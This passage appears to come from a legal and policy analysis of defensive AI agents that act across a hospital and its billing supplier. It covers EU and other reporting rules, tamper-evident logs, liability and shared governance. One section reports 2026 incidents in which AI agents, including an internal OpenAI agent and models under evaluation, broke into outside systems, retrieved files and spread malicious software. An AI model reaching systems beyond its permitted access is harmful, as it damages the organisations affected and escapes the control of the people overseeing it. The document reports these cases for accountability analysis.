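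That boundary is also a reasonable guide to the classification. An agent that opens switches to save a transformer from damage has a physical safety purpose, so it no longer serves cybersecurity alone. The case for calling the agent high-risk is weaker if separate equipment would prevent the damage anyway. But the Commission's examples leave the limits of the high-risk category unclear. Anomaly detection is high-risk in one example, where it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown, but not in another, where a human operator checks it.

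The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, includes a new Article 6(1b), under which AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. (The wider Digital Omnibus is separate and still under negotiation.) On a literal reading, this would include an agent that could black out a district by isolating the wrong substation, even if its only purpose was to stop attackers. Recital 55 supports the opposite reading, but a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it. The Commission published its draft guidelines before lawmakers adopted the Omnibus, so the final version should address this conflict. The new rule does not bring the hospital's agent under point 2, because healthcare is still not a listed area.

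The hospital's equipment could contain high-risk agents. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page describes a second route into the high-risk category, for AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. For example, the maker of an infusion pump might build in an agent that can interrupt the pump during an attack. That agent could be high-risk if the pump needs an outside safety assessment.

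According to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, the Commission earlier read the Act as covering AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices. The Omnibus narrows that coverage by excluding products that need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety.

The hospital could also make the agent high-risk by using it for a new purpose. Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so an agent bought to find intruders could qualify if managers used its login analysis to assess staff. According to Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), a vendor's commentary, an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The original developer must then supply documentation and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its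 system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignored such a clause could have to meet those duties without the developer's help.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline for Annex III systems. Duties for these systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says that Annex III systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Defensive agents may receive new models and tools several times a year, so they could soon lose this exemption.

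### Risk assessment and human control

NIS2 requires the hospital to take security measures that are appropriate and proportionate to its risks. These include risk analysis, incident handling, backups and access control. The risk analysis should cover the agent both as a defence and as a possible target, because an attacker could mislead it. The hospital's management must approve and oversee the measures and undergo training, and managers can be held liable if the hospital breaks these rules. DORA similarly gives a financial firm's management ultimate responsibility for the firm's technology risks.

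Neither NIS2 nor DORA requires a person to approve each defensive action. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that existing governance fails because it assumes an identifiable person makes each decision. Regulators may ask who isolated part of a network and find that no person made that decision at the time. This is a smaller problem under the two laws than their argument suggests, because management answers for measures it approved in advance. The hospital's board should therefore approve both the agent's purchase and its limits, including when the agent may ask a supplier to isolate a server.

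A high-risk agent would need closer supervision. The developer would have to design it so that people could understand its output, override it and stop it. The owner would have to assign this supervision to competent people with the authority to carry it out.

### Records and suppliers

A high-risk system must record events automatically, and the deployer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. NIS2 sets no comparable period for an agent's logs. In practice the hospital still needs them, because without them it could not explain an incident to the authorities or show that its measures worked.

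NIS2 also requires the hospital to consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier, including the billing company and whichever company sells or runs the agent. The directive does not give the hospital a right to inspect either company, so the hospital has to obtain one by contract. DORA sets more specific rules for financial firms. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, and those contracts must cover matters such as help during incidents and the right to terminate. Contracts for critical functions must also include audit rights.

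If an agent is high-risk, the AI Act extends this control further up the supply chain. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the agent's developer and the suppliers of its model and tools must agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The Omnibus also reduces duplication, because a high-risk agent that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

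### One attack starts several reporting clocks

Suppose the hospital establishes at 02:00 on Monday that an attacker is using stolen accounts and has read staff data. The billing company finds the attacker on its server at 06:00 and tells the hospital at 07:00 that the attacker has copied patients' invoices. Assume that NIS2 covers both organisations, that the incident is significant for each, and that the data breaches put people at risk.

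| Who reports | Law | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | NIS2 | Its discovery at 02:00 on Monday | Early warning by 02:00 on Tuesday, fuller notification by 02:00 on Thursday |
| Hospital | GDPR, for staff data | Its discovery at 02:00 on Monday | 02:00 on Thursday |
| Hospital | GDPR, for patient data | The company's message at 07:00 on Monday | 07:00 on Thursday |
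| Billing company | NIS2 | Its discovery at 06:00 on Monday | Early warning by 06:00 on Tuesday, fuller notification by 06:00 on Thursday |
| Billing company | GDPR, as the hospital's processor | Its discovery that the attacker copied the invoices | Must tell the hospital without undue delay |
| Agent's developer | Cyber Resilience Act, if the attacker exploited a flaw in the agent | The developer's discovery of the exploitation | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 hours |

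NIS2 requires a final report within a month of the fuller notification. For an exploited flaw, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the developer to submit a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

NIS2 covers the billing company only if its services fit a listed category, such as cloud computing or managed IT services. If the company is a licensed payment institution, it reports under DORA instead. It must then send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If it classified the attack as major at 08:00 on Monday, it would have to notify the financial regulator by noon that day.

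Reporting deadlines generally run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. It is unsettled whether an agent's alert at 02:00 counts as awareness if no person reads it until 08:00. The hospital would be prudent to count from the alert whenever the agent's confidence was high enough for it to act.

A mistaken defensive action can also cause a reportable incident. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability or security of data or services, whether or not harm was intended. If the hospital's agent causes a healthy server to be isolated and dozens of clinics cannot bill for a day, the company may have to report the outage even though there was no attack.

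As a result, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, organisations have to report the same event to several authorities, with similar but not identical forms and deadlines. The wider Digital Omnibus would create a single reporting channel. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the proposal would leave NIS2's thresholds, deadlines and recipients unchanged, so the hospital would have less paperwork but no extra time for its NIS2 reports. Its deadline for GDPR reports would be extended from 72 to 96 hours. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE, in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), wants the channel to cover AI Act reports as well.

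None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating the cyber provisions in June, and the package also needs the European Parliament's agreement. The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026) would clarify which country's authorities supervise an organisation under NIS2.

### The United States and Singapore

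In the United States, most material written specifically for agents is voluntary, including NIST's work on agent identity. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* cites Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who contrasts a voluntary federal process for advanced models with binding duties in California. Those duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, so they could bind the developer of the model inside the hospital's agent, but not the hospital.

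Some state security rules apply to agent owners because they cover whatever tools an organisation uses. New York State requires general hospitals to run a cybersecurity programme, assess their risks, keep audit trails and set security policies for outside service providers. A hospital must notify the state health department within 72 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. New York's financial regulator has similar rules for banks and insurers. A New York hospital would therefore have to include its agent in its risk assessment, even though no state rule mentions defensive agents. Federal health privacy rules also require the hospital and its billing company to have security measures.

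Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users act responsibly. To follow this guidance, the hospital would give the agent a narrow task and few tools, divide responsibility clearly between itself and the developer, test and monitor the agent, and train the analysts who rely on it.

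The framework is voluntary and covers agents in general, so it does not determine when one organisation's agent may disrupt another's server. Singapore's binding duties come from its Cybersecurity Act, which requires owners of computer systems that the government has designated as critical, including some in healthcare, to report certain incidents within two hours.

Voluntary frameworks are still useful to a hospital that wants a checklist or contract terms. But as Biometric Update points out, standards cannot establish who must follow them, who inspects compliance or what penalties apply.

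### Which legal rules can software enforce?

An agent that acts within seconds leaves no time for a lawyer to review each action. Yazdinejad and colleagues want designers to turn principles such as accountability and proportionality into "enforceable operational rules". The program that checks the agent's permissions could apply legal rules in the same way, if it has the facts it needs and someone has already settled what the law requires.

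| Legal question | What software can enforce | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| How long may the agent keep usernames? | Delete them 30 days after the case closes | The period, and whether an investigation justifies an exception |
| Where may the agent send them? | Block every recipient and country that is not on a list | Who belongs on the list |
| When is a report due? | Start a timer and alert the duty officer | Whether the incident is significant |
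| Is this username necessary? | Withhold it until the supplier reports that it cannot find the session otherwise | Requests that do not fit the usual pattern |
| Is isolating the server proportionate? | Limit the duration and exclude named servers | Whether the benefit justifies the harm to others |

Retention periods and forbidden destinations are easy to turn into software rules because software can compare a date or an address with a fixed value. The hospital can test these rules before an attack, and they apply equally to every message. They still depend on accurate data, so a rule that blocks transfers outside approved countries will fail if an approved supplier stores its backups elsewhere without disclosing it.

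Necessity and proportionality depend on circumstances that a fixed threshold may miss. If the billing company's software treated an outage as significant only when it affected more than 20 clinics, it would overlook an outage that delayed treatment at the region's only dialysis clinic. A threshold of one clinic would catch that case but would also flag many trivial faults. A language model could weigh the circumstances and write a convincing justification, but an attacker could mislead it, so it would be more useful for collecting the facts a duty officer needs.

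People can make some of these judgements in advance. NIS2's proportionality test concerns the hospital's security measures as a whole, so the board can apply it when it approves the agent's limits. Under the GDPR, necessity depends on the particular data and purpose, so ordinary warnings can use pre-approved message formats, but a request for an unusual record needs a new decision.

When the answer is uncertain, the software should default to the action that would be easier to correct if it proved wrong. An early warning under NIS2 can be brief, the hospital can correct it later, and sending one does not by itself increase the hospital's liability. The software could prepare the warning at once and send it shortly before the deadline if nobody has decided whether to send it. Isolation is harder to correct, so the agent should ask before isolating anything unless the supplier has agreed to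 emergency powers.

The main objection to automated compliance is that a misinterpretation of the law leads to a wrong decision every time the software applies it. The law can also change at short notice, as it did when the Omnibus moved the AI Act's deadline. Organisations should therefore record, for each rule in the software, the legal provision it implements, the person responsible for it and the date of its next review. Regulators and courts will apply the law itself, so passing the software's check is not a defence if the rule was wrong.

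The hospital and the billing company may also write different rules, especially if they are in different countries. One option is to let a message through only if both sets of rules allow it, but that does not work if one country's law requires a disclosure that the other's prohibits. The software can detect such a conflict, but the organisations' lawyers have to resolve it, preferably before an attack.

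## How are actions traced, and who answers for the harm?

At 6:30 a.m. an engineer at the billing company finds that the server the company's agent disconnected during the night is healthy. Dozens of clinics have been unable to send invoices for more than four hours. To find out why, and later who should pay, staff have to trace the action through the audit logs of two organisations, and each organisation can read only its own logs.

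### Following the isolation back through two logs

In this invented case, the entries read as follows, from the latest event to the earliest:

| Log | Recorded time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 06:30:00 | Engineer finds server vm-0c41 healthy |
| Supplier | 02:08:52 | Supplier's agent isolates vm-0c41 under ticket 90213 |
| Supplier | 02:08:49 | Supplier's agent accepts a request from "Hospital" |
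| Hospital | 02:10:04 | Agent requests isolation of BILLING-3 in case H-4471 |
| Hospital | 01:52:10 | Agent finds 27 suspicious logins from BILLING-3 |

The audit trail breaks between the supplier and the hospital. The two organisations use different names for the server and different case numbers. The supplier recorded only the hospital's name, so it cannot tell whether the request came from the hospital's main agent or from a helper that had no authority to ask for isolation. Their clocks also disagree, so the records show the supplier's agent isolating the server 72 seconds before the hospital asked it to, and the hospital's request appears not to have caused the isolation.

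Each organisation may have logged its own agents properly, but nobody can link their records. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that accountability has to follow an agent across platforms, because an identity that works on one platform may mean nothing on another.

Staff can correct the clocks if both organisations recorded the times of a message and its reply. Let T1 be the time at which the hospital sent the request, T2 the time at which the supplier received it, T3 the time at which the supplier replied and T4 the time at which the hospital received the reply. Each organisation uses its own clock. The supplier's clock then differs from the hospital's by

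((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

If the hospital sent its request at 02:10:04.0 and the supplier recorded it at 02:08:49.2, the first difference is −74.8 seconds. If the supplier replied at 02:08:52.2 and the hospital received the reply at 02:10:07.4, the second is −75.2 seconds. The supplier's clock is therefore 75 seconds slow, and the isolation came 3 seconds after the request. The formula assumes that messages take the same time in both directions, which is usually close enough for this purpose.

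Even when the organisations' logs are joined, they may not explain the agent's decision. The hospital's log gives a count of suspicious logins but not the records that its agent read. If an attacker planted those records, investigators need the original text, the agent's instructions and the version of its model. The security vendor or the model developer may hold some of this information. Running the agent again is a poor substitute, because a language model may respond differently the second time.

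### Shared identifiers, hash chains and signed segments

The easiest fix is a shared identifier. The hospital's agent gives the incident a number, and both organisations write it into every related log entry, together with the agent's identity and an agreed name for the server. Helper agents pass the same number on. The supplier should also include in its reply the fingerprint (hash) of the request it is answering. Nobody can compute that fingerprint before the request exists, so the reply must have come later, even if its timestamp is earlier.

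Shared identifiers do not stop anyone from editing a log afterwards. A hash chain makes edits visible because each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before. If H is the function that produces the fingerprint, the value stored with entry *n* is

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

Suppose someone at the supplier changes the recorded time of the isolation from 02:08:52 to 02:20:00. The entry's fingerprint would no longer match the value used to build the next entry. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate every later value.

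Whoever controls the whole log can rewrite its history or delete the last few entries. The supplier and the hospital should therefore exchange their logs' latest fingerprints at short intervals, perhaps every minute. Neither can then change its earlier entries without contradicting a fingerprint that the other holds. Entries added since the last exchange remain unprotected, so an agent should send a new fingerprint with any request that could interrupt a service.

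Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation also sign the segment of the log that covers its own agents' actions. A shared identity system then links the segments into one trail. The software that enforces the agent's limits should write and sign the entries, as in the Agent Trust Infrastructure log, because a misled agent might record its own actions inaccurately.

As with a credential, a signature proves whose key signed a record, but not that the record is true. The hospital's software can correctly sign an entry about 27 suspicious logins that an attacker faked. It can also sign a log after someone has left out an action. A participant who signs a record has, in the words of Reid and colleagues, "committed to its accuracy". That commitment is still useful, because an organisation that later changes its account has to explain the earlier one.

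Records from both organisations provide better evidence. If the hospital's log shows a request and the supplier's signed receipt contains that request's fingerprint, neither can plausibly deny the exchange. For the attack itself, investigators would need a source the attacker did not control, such as a network provider's traffic records.

### Complete logs and confidentiality

Investigators want complete logs, but the supplier's logs would show the hospital which other clinics use the server and how the supplier detects intruders. The hospital's logs might contain staff names and patient details. Lawyers may also object to sharing logs, since a log handed over to help with repairs could become evidence in a claim for damages.

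The organisations can exchange fingerprints during normal operation and disclose the contents only after an incident. A Merkle tree makes this selective disclosure practical. Software computes a fingerprint of each log entry, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains, which the partner stores. The supplier can later prove to the hospital that an entry was in a log of 1,048,576 entries by revealing only that entry and 20 fingerprints, because 2^20 = 1,048,576. The hospital learns nothing about the other entries, provided that each contained a random value to stop the hospital from guessing its contents.

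Selective disclosure lets the supplier choose which log entries to reveal, so it could disclose the hospital's request but withhold an internal alert that the request looked suspicious. In a serious dispute, the two organisations could appoint an independent examiner who may read both complete logs but reports only what is relevant to the incident.

Deletion rules also conflict with a log that can't be altered. The hospital can store names separately and put only a fingerprint of each in the chain, computed from the name and a random value. When the retention period ends, it deletes the name and the random value. The chain still works, but the remaining fingerprint no longer helps anyone identify the employee.

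### Who found out, and when, in the incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached the systems of real organisations. Most were being tested or used internally at AI companies, and none was a defensive agent at work.

The best-documented case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. It retrieved non-public files and created a small test file on the server. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, presumably because they use American time.

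OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, the company emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive earlier that month, about a week before the notification, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

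Outsiders still cannot fully check what the agent took. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials or personal information. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, a less reliable secondary account, lists credentials among the material retrieved. The government's review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update, but the government has published only the review's recommendations.

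The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies. It also describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence for a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. The recommendation on reporting is more cautious than the headlines. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes it as saying that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports.

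OpenAI has faced political pressure but no penalty. Some experts wanted a prosecution, but the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics expects no consequences for the company. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the law should not let anyone argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

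On 16 July, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents took part. A victim that could block only one agent at a time would have needed to know that they all had the same owner.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had reached outside systems during evaluations, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Anadolu Agency reported that the models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package made by one model had run on 15 systems. As in OpenAI's case, much of the evidence was in the company's own test records.

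Spain's data protection agency has received its first notification of a data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. According to Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue*, the agent looked for weaknesses until it could log in, then found others that let it change personal data and open invoices. The article says the agent went rogue, but the agency's quoted statement does not identify who deployed it, and a criminal may have directed it. The organisation that holds the data may have to report a breach before anyone knows whose agent caused it.

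Unlike these victims, a hospital and its supplier know each other and can agree on identifiers beforehand. Delays could still cause problems. If the supplier deleted its logs after 60 days and the hospital took 83 days to report a mistake, the supplier would have nothing to compare with the hospital's account. Their agreement should therefore set a common retention period and name a contact who reads urgent messages, rather than rely on a public mailbox.

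### CrowdStrike and the cost of a defensive mistake

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is the clearest example of defensive software harming its users. On 19 July, the company sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on individual computers. The update defined 21 data fields, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. A flaw in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the update through, and the company had not released the update to a small group of customers first.

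CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million devices. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's own systems and slow recovery, and argued that their contract limited its liability. Its lawyers had earlier put that liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of Delta's claimed loss. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, along with part of a fraud claim, but did not decide whether the claims were true.

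Delta alleges in its trespass claim that it had turned off automatic updates and that CrowdStrike changed its computers anyway. The claim matters for agents that work across organisations because a security vendor with deep access to a customer's systems can face the same question as the hospital about whether the system owner's consent covered a particular change.

People outside the contract have a weaker legal position. In 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a proposed class action by airline passengers, ruling that the federal airline deregulation law overrode their claims. That law would not apply to the clinics that use the billing server, but they too might have no contract with whoever made the mistake.

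CrowdStrike's error was easy to trace because one company had sent the same file to its customers, but those customers still had to argue about who should pay. A wrongful isolation could involve a misled agent, a careless supplier and a flawed model, so a court would have more causes to separate and probably less evidence for each.

### Contract, negligence and agency law

Four organisations may have contributed to the isolation of the healthy server. Their responsibility depends on national law and on their contracts, but the usual claims look like this:

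| Organisation | What it controlled | Likely claim against it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its agent's goal, limits and evidence | The supplier claims breach of their agreement or a careless false statement | The agreement may permit honest mistakes |
| Supplier | Whether its agent obeyed the request | Clinics claim under their service contracts | Those contracts may cap compensation |
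| Security vendor | The agent's design, tests and updates | The hospital claims under its purchase contract | Caps and exclusions |
| Model developer | The model's behaviour and its warnings about known weaknesses | The vendor claims under its licence | It is hard to prove that the model caused the error |

Contract law is usually the most direct way to decide who answers for the harm. If the written consent allowed isolation for up to two hours on specified evidence, a court can compare those terms with the log. A request made without the required evidence would probably breach the agreement, but a mistaken request that met every condition might not, and the supplier would then bear the loss. The parties should state which outcome they want, because a vague term such as "reasonable security measures" leaves the decision to a judge years later.

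An organisation is liable in negligence if it owed someone a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the loss. The hospital might be at fault if its staff knew that the agent often misread that type of log. The supplier might share the blame if its agent never compared the request with its own records. But many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a clinic that lost a day's invoicing might recover nothing from the hospital. A patient injured by the outage would have a stronger claim.

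Under agency law, an agent has to be a person or an organisation, so an AI agent is a tool of its owner and cannot share the blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was answerable for itself. By analogy, a hospital could not avoid responsibility for its AI agent's false warning by blaming the agent.

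Under the law on human representatives, a company that leads outsiders to believe someone may act for it can be bound by that person's actions even after privately withdrawing their authority. A supplier that receives a properly signed request might argue by analogy that it could rely on the request until the hospital announced the revocation. The argument would be weaker if the supplier had not checked the revocation list.

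Knowledge is harder to attribute. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That worked because the software followed fixed rules. Nobody specifies in advance each step that an agent built on a language model will take, so a court would probably look at the risks its owner and vendor knew about when they set its limits.

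### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026 (Legal 500, *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability*, 2026), and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An agent that a hospital bought in 2025 stays under the older rules, though a later update that substantially modifies it may bring it under the new ones. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company.

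The billing company and the clinics could not claim compensation under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, or damage to data they do not use for professional purposes at all. But if the isolated server also sent appointment lists to a dialysis clinic, and a patient fell seriously ill after missing treatment, the patient could claim against the security vendor as the agent's manufacturer. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the patient could also claim against the model developer as the maker of a component.

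The patient would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. Weightmans' *Product Liability Shake Up On The Horizon* (2026) explains the same distinction between defect and carelessness in current UK law. An agent is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a wrong decision does not by itself make it defective. A court can consider the agent's ability to learn, its interaction with other products and its cybersecurity.

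The outcome of such a case could depend on the agent's logs. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. A vendor whose agent keeps poor records therefore risks being unable to rebut these presumptions.

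The hospital would not normally be liable under the directive, because it neither made nor sold the agent. It could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent outside the vendor's control, for example by replacing its model and safety limits. Otherwise the patient would have to sue the hospital for negligence or under national health law. The vendor cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract. An attacker's involvement does not reduce that liability if a defect in the agent also caused the harm.

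The UK is considering similar changes. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation opened on 8 October 2026. It proposes to treat software and AI systems as products, and in some cases to presume a defect unless the defendant proves otherwise, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Law Commission Consults On Proposals For Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026). Final recommendations are unlikely before late 2027. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's AI safeguards.

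### Should the agent's owner always pay?

Under strict owner responsibility, the hospital would pay for any wrongful isolation that its agent requested, even if no one had been careless. The supplier would know whom to claim from without first having to find out whether the error arose in the hospital's settings, the vendor's code or the model.

Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives two traditional reasons for strict liability: injured people struggle to get evidence, and manufacturers can spread losses through insurance or prices. The first reason fits this case well, because the supplier cannot inspect the hospital's agent. The second fits less well, because a small public hospital may be less able to absorb a loss than a large billing company.

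Strict responsibility would also give the hospital a reason to consider the supplier's losses before asking for isolation. But a supplier that could always recover its losses would have less reason to check requests. The hospital might also become too cautious about requesting isolations that mainly protect other clinics, because it would pay for every false alarm and gain little when the threat was real.

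With shared responsibility, each organisation pays according to what it controlled. Suppose an outage costs the supplier $100,000. A court finds that poor evidence from the hospital caused half of the loss, the supplier's failure to check caused 30%, and a software flaw that the vendor knew about caused 20%. The hospital owes $50,000 and the vendor $20,000, while the supplier bears the remaining $30,000. This gives each organisation a reason to improve the part it controls. But the supplier may have to sue both the hospital and the vendor and pay experts to establish those percentages, which could cost more than the supplier recovers.

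A combination is probably better for organisations that already have a contract. The hospital would promptly compensate the supplier, minus a fixed share if the supplier skipped an agreed check, and then recover what it could from the vendor. The hospital chose the agent and its limits, so it is better placed than the supplier to pursue the vendor. The rule should cover only requests for action. Ordinary warnings leave the decision to the supplier, and hospitals would be reluctant to send them if they could be liable for every honest mistake.

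Outsiders need separate protection because they never accepted the agreement between the organisations. The Product Liability Directive makes all liable manufacturers jointly and severally responsible, so an injured patient can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide it. Lawmakers could extend this approach to agent owners, but it would be fair only if the company that paid could use the audit trail to show what the others had done.

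### Insurance and indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss. The vendor might indemnify the hospital for errors in the agent, and the hospital might indemnify the supplier for mistaken requests. The two promises often differ in size. If the hospital owes the supplier $300,000 and the vendor's promise is capped at $100,000, the hospital has to pay the remaining $200,000 itself. It should compare the caps before connecting its agent to anyone else's.

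The organisations could instead agree that each bears its own losses, as companies in offshore oil projects often do. They would then not have to trace every small outage. But the hospital would have much less financial reason to avoid false alarms, and the agreement would not bind the clinics, so it suits short interruptions better than serious ones.

Insurance can pay a victim even when the responsible company cannot. However, many cyber policies are poorly suited to covering a mistaken isolation. Some cover interruptions caused by an attack but not by a mistaken defensive action, unless the customer has bought separate cover for system failures. Many pay only after a waiting period of several hours, so the insurer might pay nothing for a four-hour outage. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, has also offered optional clauses that exclude generative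 AI from general liability policies. The hospital should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers an agent's action on another organisation's system.

If thousands of customers rely on the same agent or model, one error could leave insurers facing claims from all of them at once. After the CrowdStrike outage, the insurance company Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of those losses. Insurers can limit their exposure with lower caps or higher prices, but customers then carry more of the risk.

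For essential services, the government could accept the liability. The newsletter writer geomastery proposes this for Australia in *a harder target*. Under this proposal, if the state provides automated defence to small operators and a change takes a treatment plant offline at night, the state would be liable, because it would be asking those operators to run a risk that they "did not choose and cannot price". Public cover could persuade small hospitals to take part, but it would also give everyone less reason to prevent mistakes. To limit this, the government could pay only if an operator had kept verifiable logs and stayed within agreed limits, and could recover the money from a careless vendor.

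## Who should set and run the rules that the organisations share?

The hospital and the billing company can agree on log identifiers, permitted requests and compensation in a contract. Separate contracts become unmanageable with more partners. If 40 hospitals each dealt with the same 50 suppliers, they would need 2,000 contracts, whereas all 90 organisations could sign one set of common terms. Someone then has to write those terms, remove agents that cause harm and decide who may join.

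Reid and colleagues note that the participants can set up a shared framework by mutual agreement, or a single mediating party can set the terms for everyone. A state could also register agents, or organisations could follow open standards that nobody operates.

| Question | Members' agreement | Security vendor or platform | State register | Open standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits members? | The members or their board | The vendor | A public authority | Nobody; anyone may adopt the standard |
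| Who can expel an agent? | The board, for the whole group | The vendor | The authority | Nobody; each organisation can only refuse it |
| Who sees the data? | The recipients, and the centre if messages pass through it | Often the vendor, for all its customers | The authority sees registrations and perhaps every check | The organisations that exchange it |
| What if the operator fails or an attacker takes it over? | Members can still deal directly if they hold one another's keys | All customers may lose the service or receive false instructions | Central checks stop, or forged entries pass as genuine | There is no operator to lose, but nobody coordinates the response to a flaw |

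Under any of these arrangements, the supplier still decides what others may do on its server.

### Agreements among members

Many industries already have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where members exchange threat information. Health-ISAC serves healthcare organisations and FS-ISAC serves financial firms. Members accept common rules on confidentiality and usually pay a fee that depends on their size. The Cyber Threat Alliance also requires each member to contribute a minimum amount of threat information, so no member can benefit without sharing.

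These centres show that competitors can run a common scheme for years, but they mainly distribute warnings and advice. Membership does not entitle a hospital's agent to have another organisation's server isolated, so an agreement that covers such requests needs further terms. The terms below draw on controls that Reid and colleagues propose for agents in general, with the hospital's details added as an illustration.

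- Shared meanings. A common dictionary defines words such as "isolate" and "authorised", and the messaging software rejects messages in the wrong format. The agreement also fixes a date on which all members switch to a new version, so that two agents never use different definitions.
- Permitted requests. The agreement lists the requests that agents may send, and each system owner marks the ones it accepts and from whom. The billing company might accept warnings from every member but isolation requests only from its own clients.
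- Joint testing. An agent must pass a test with other members' agents before it joins, and again after a major change such as a new model. Members also disclose which company's model they use. Otherwise, the group cannot tell how many agents might make the same mistake at once.
- Incident response. Members report failures to the group even if the damage stayed inside one organisation, because others may have the same fault. They agree in advance who leads the response to a data leak.
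- Dispute settlement. The agreement names an arbitrator, the evidence each side must produce and the interpretation that prevails. Without this, each organisation can insist that its own agent acted correctly.
- Exit. When a member leaves, the others revoke its agents' credentials by a fixed hour and delete its data on an agreed schedule. Both sides keep the logs they need for open disputes.

The agreement also needs a fair way to remove an agent. Any member should be able to block an agent from its own systems immediately, but no single member should be able to expel a competitor from the group. The board could first limit the agent to issuing warnings, then suspend it, and expel its owner only after a hearing. Reid and colleagues cite classical research on shared natural resources, which found that monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions can prevent overuse. Graduated sanctions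 could also help here because members are more likely to report a fault if the first report does not lead to expulsion.

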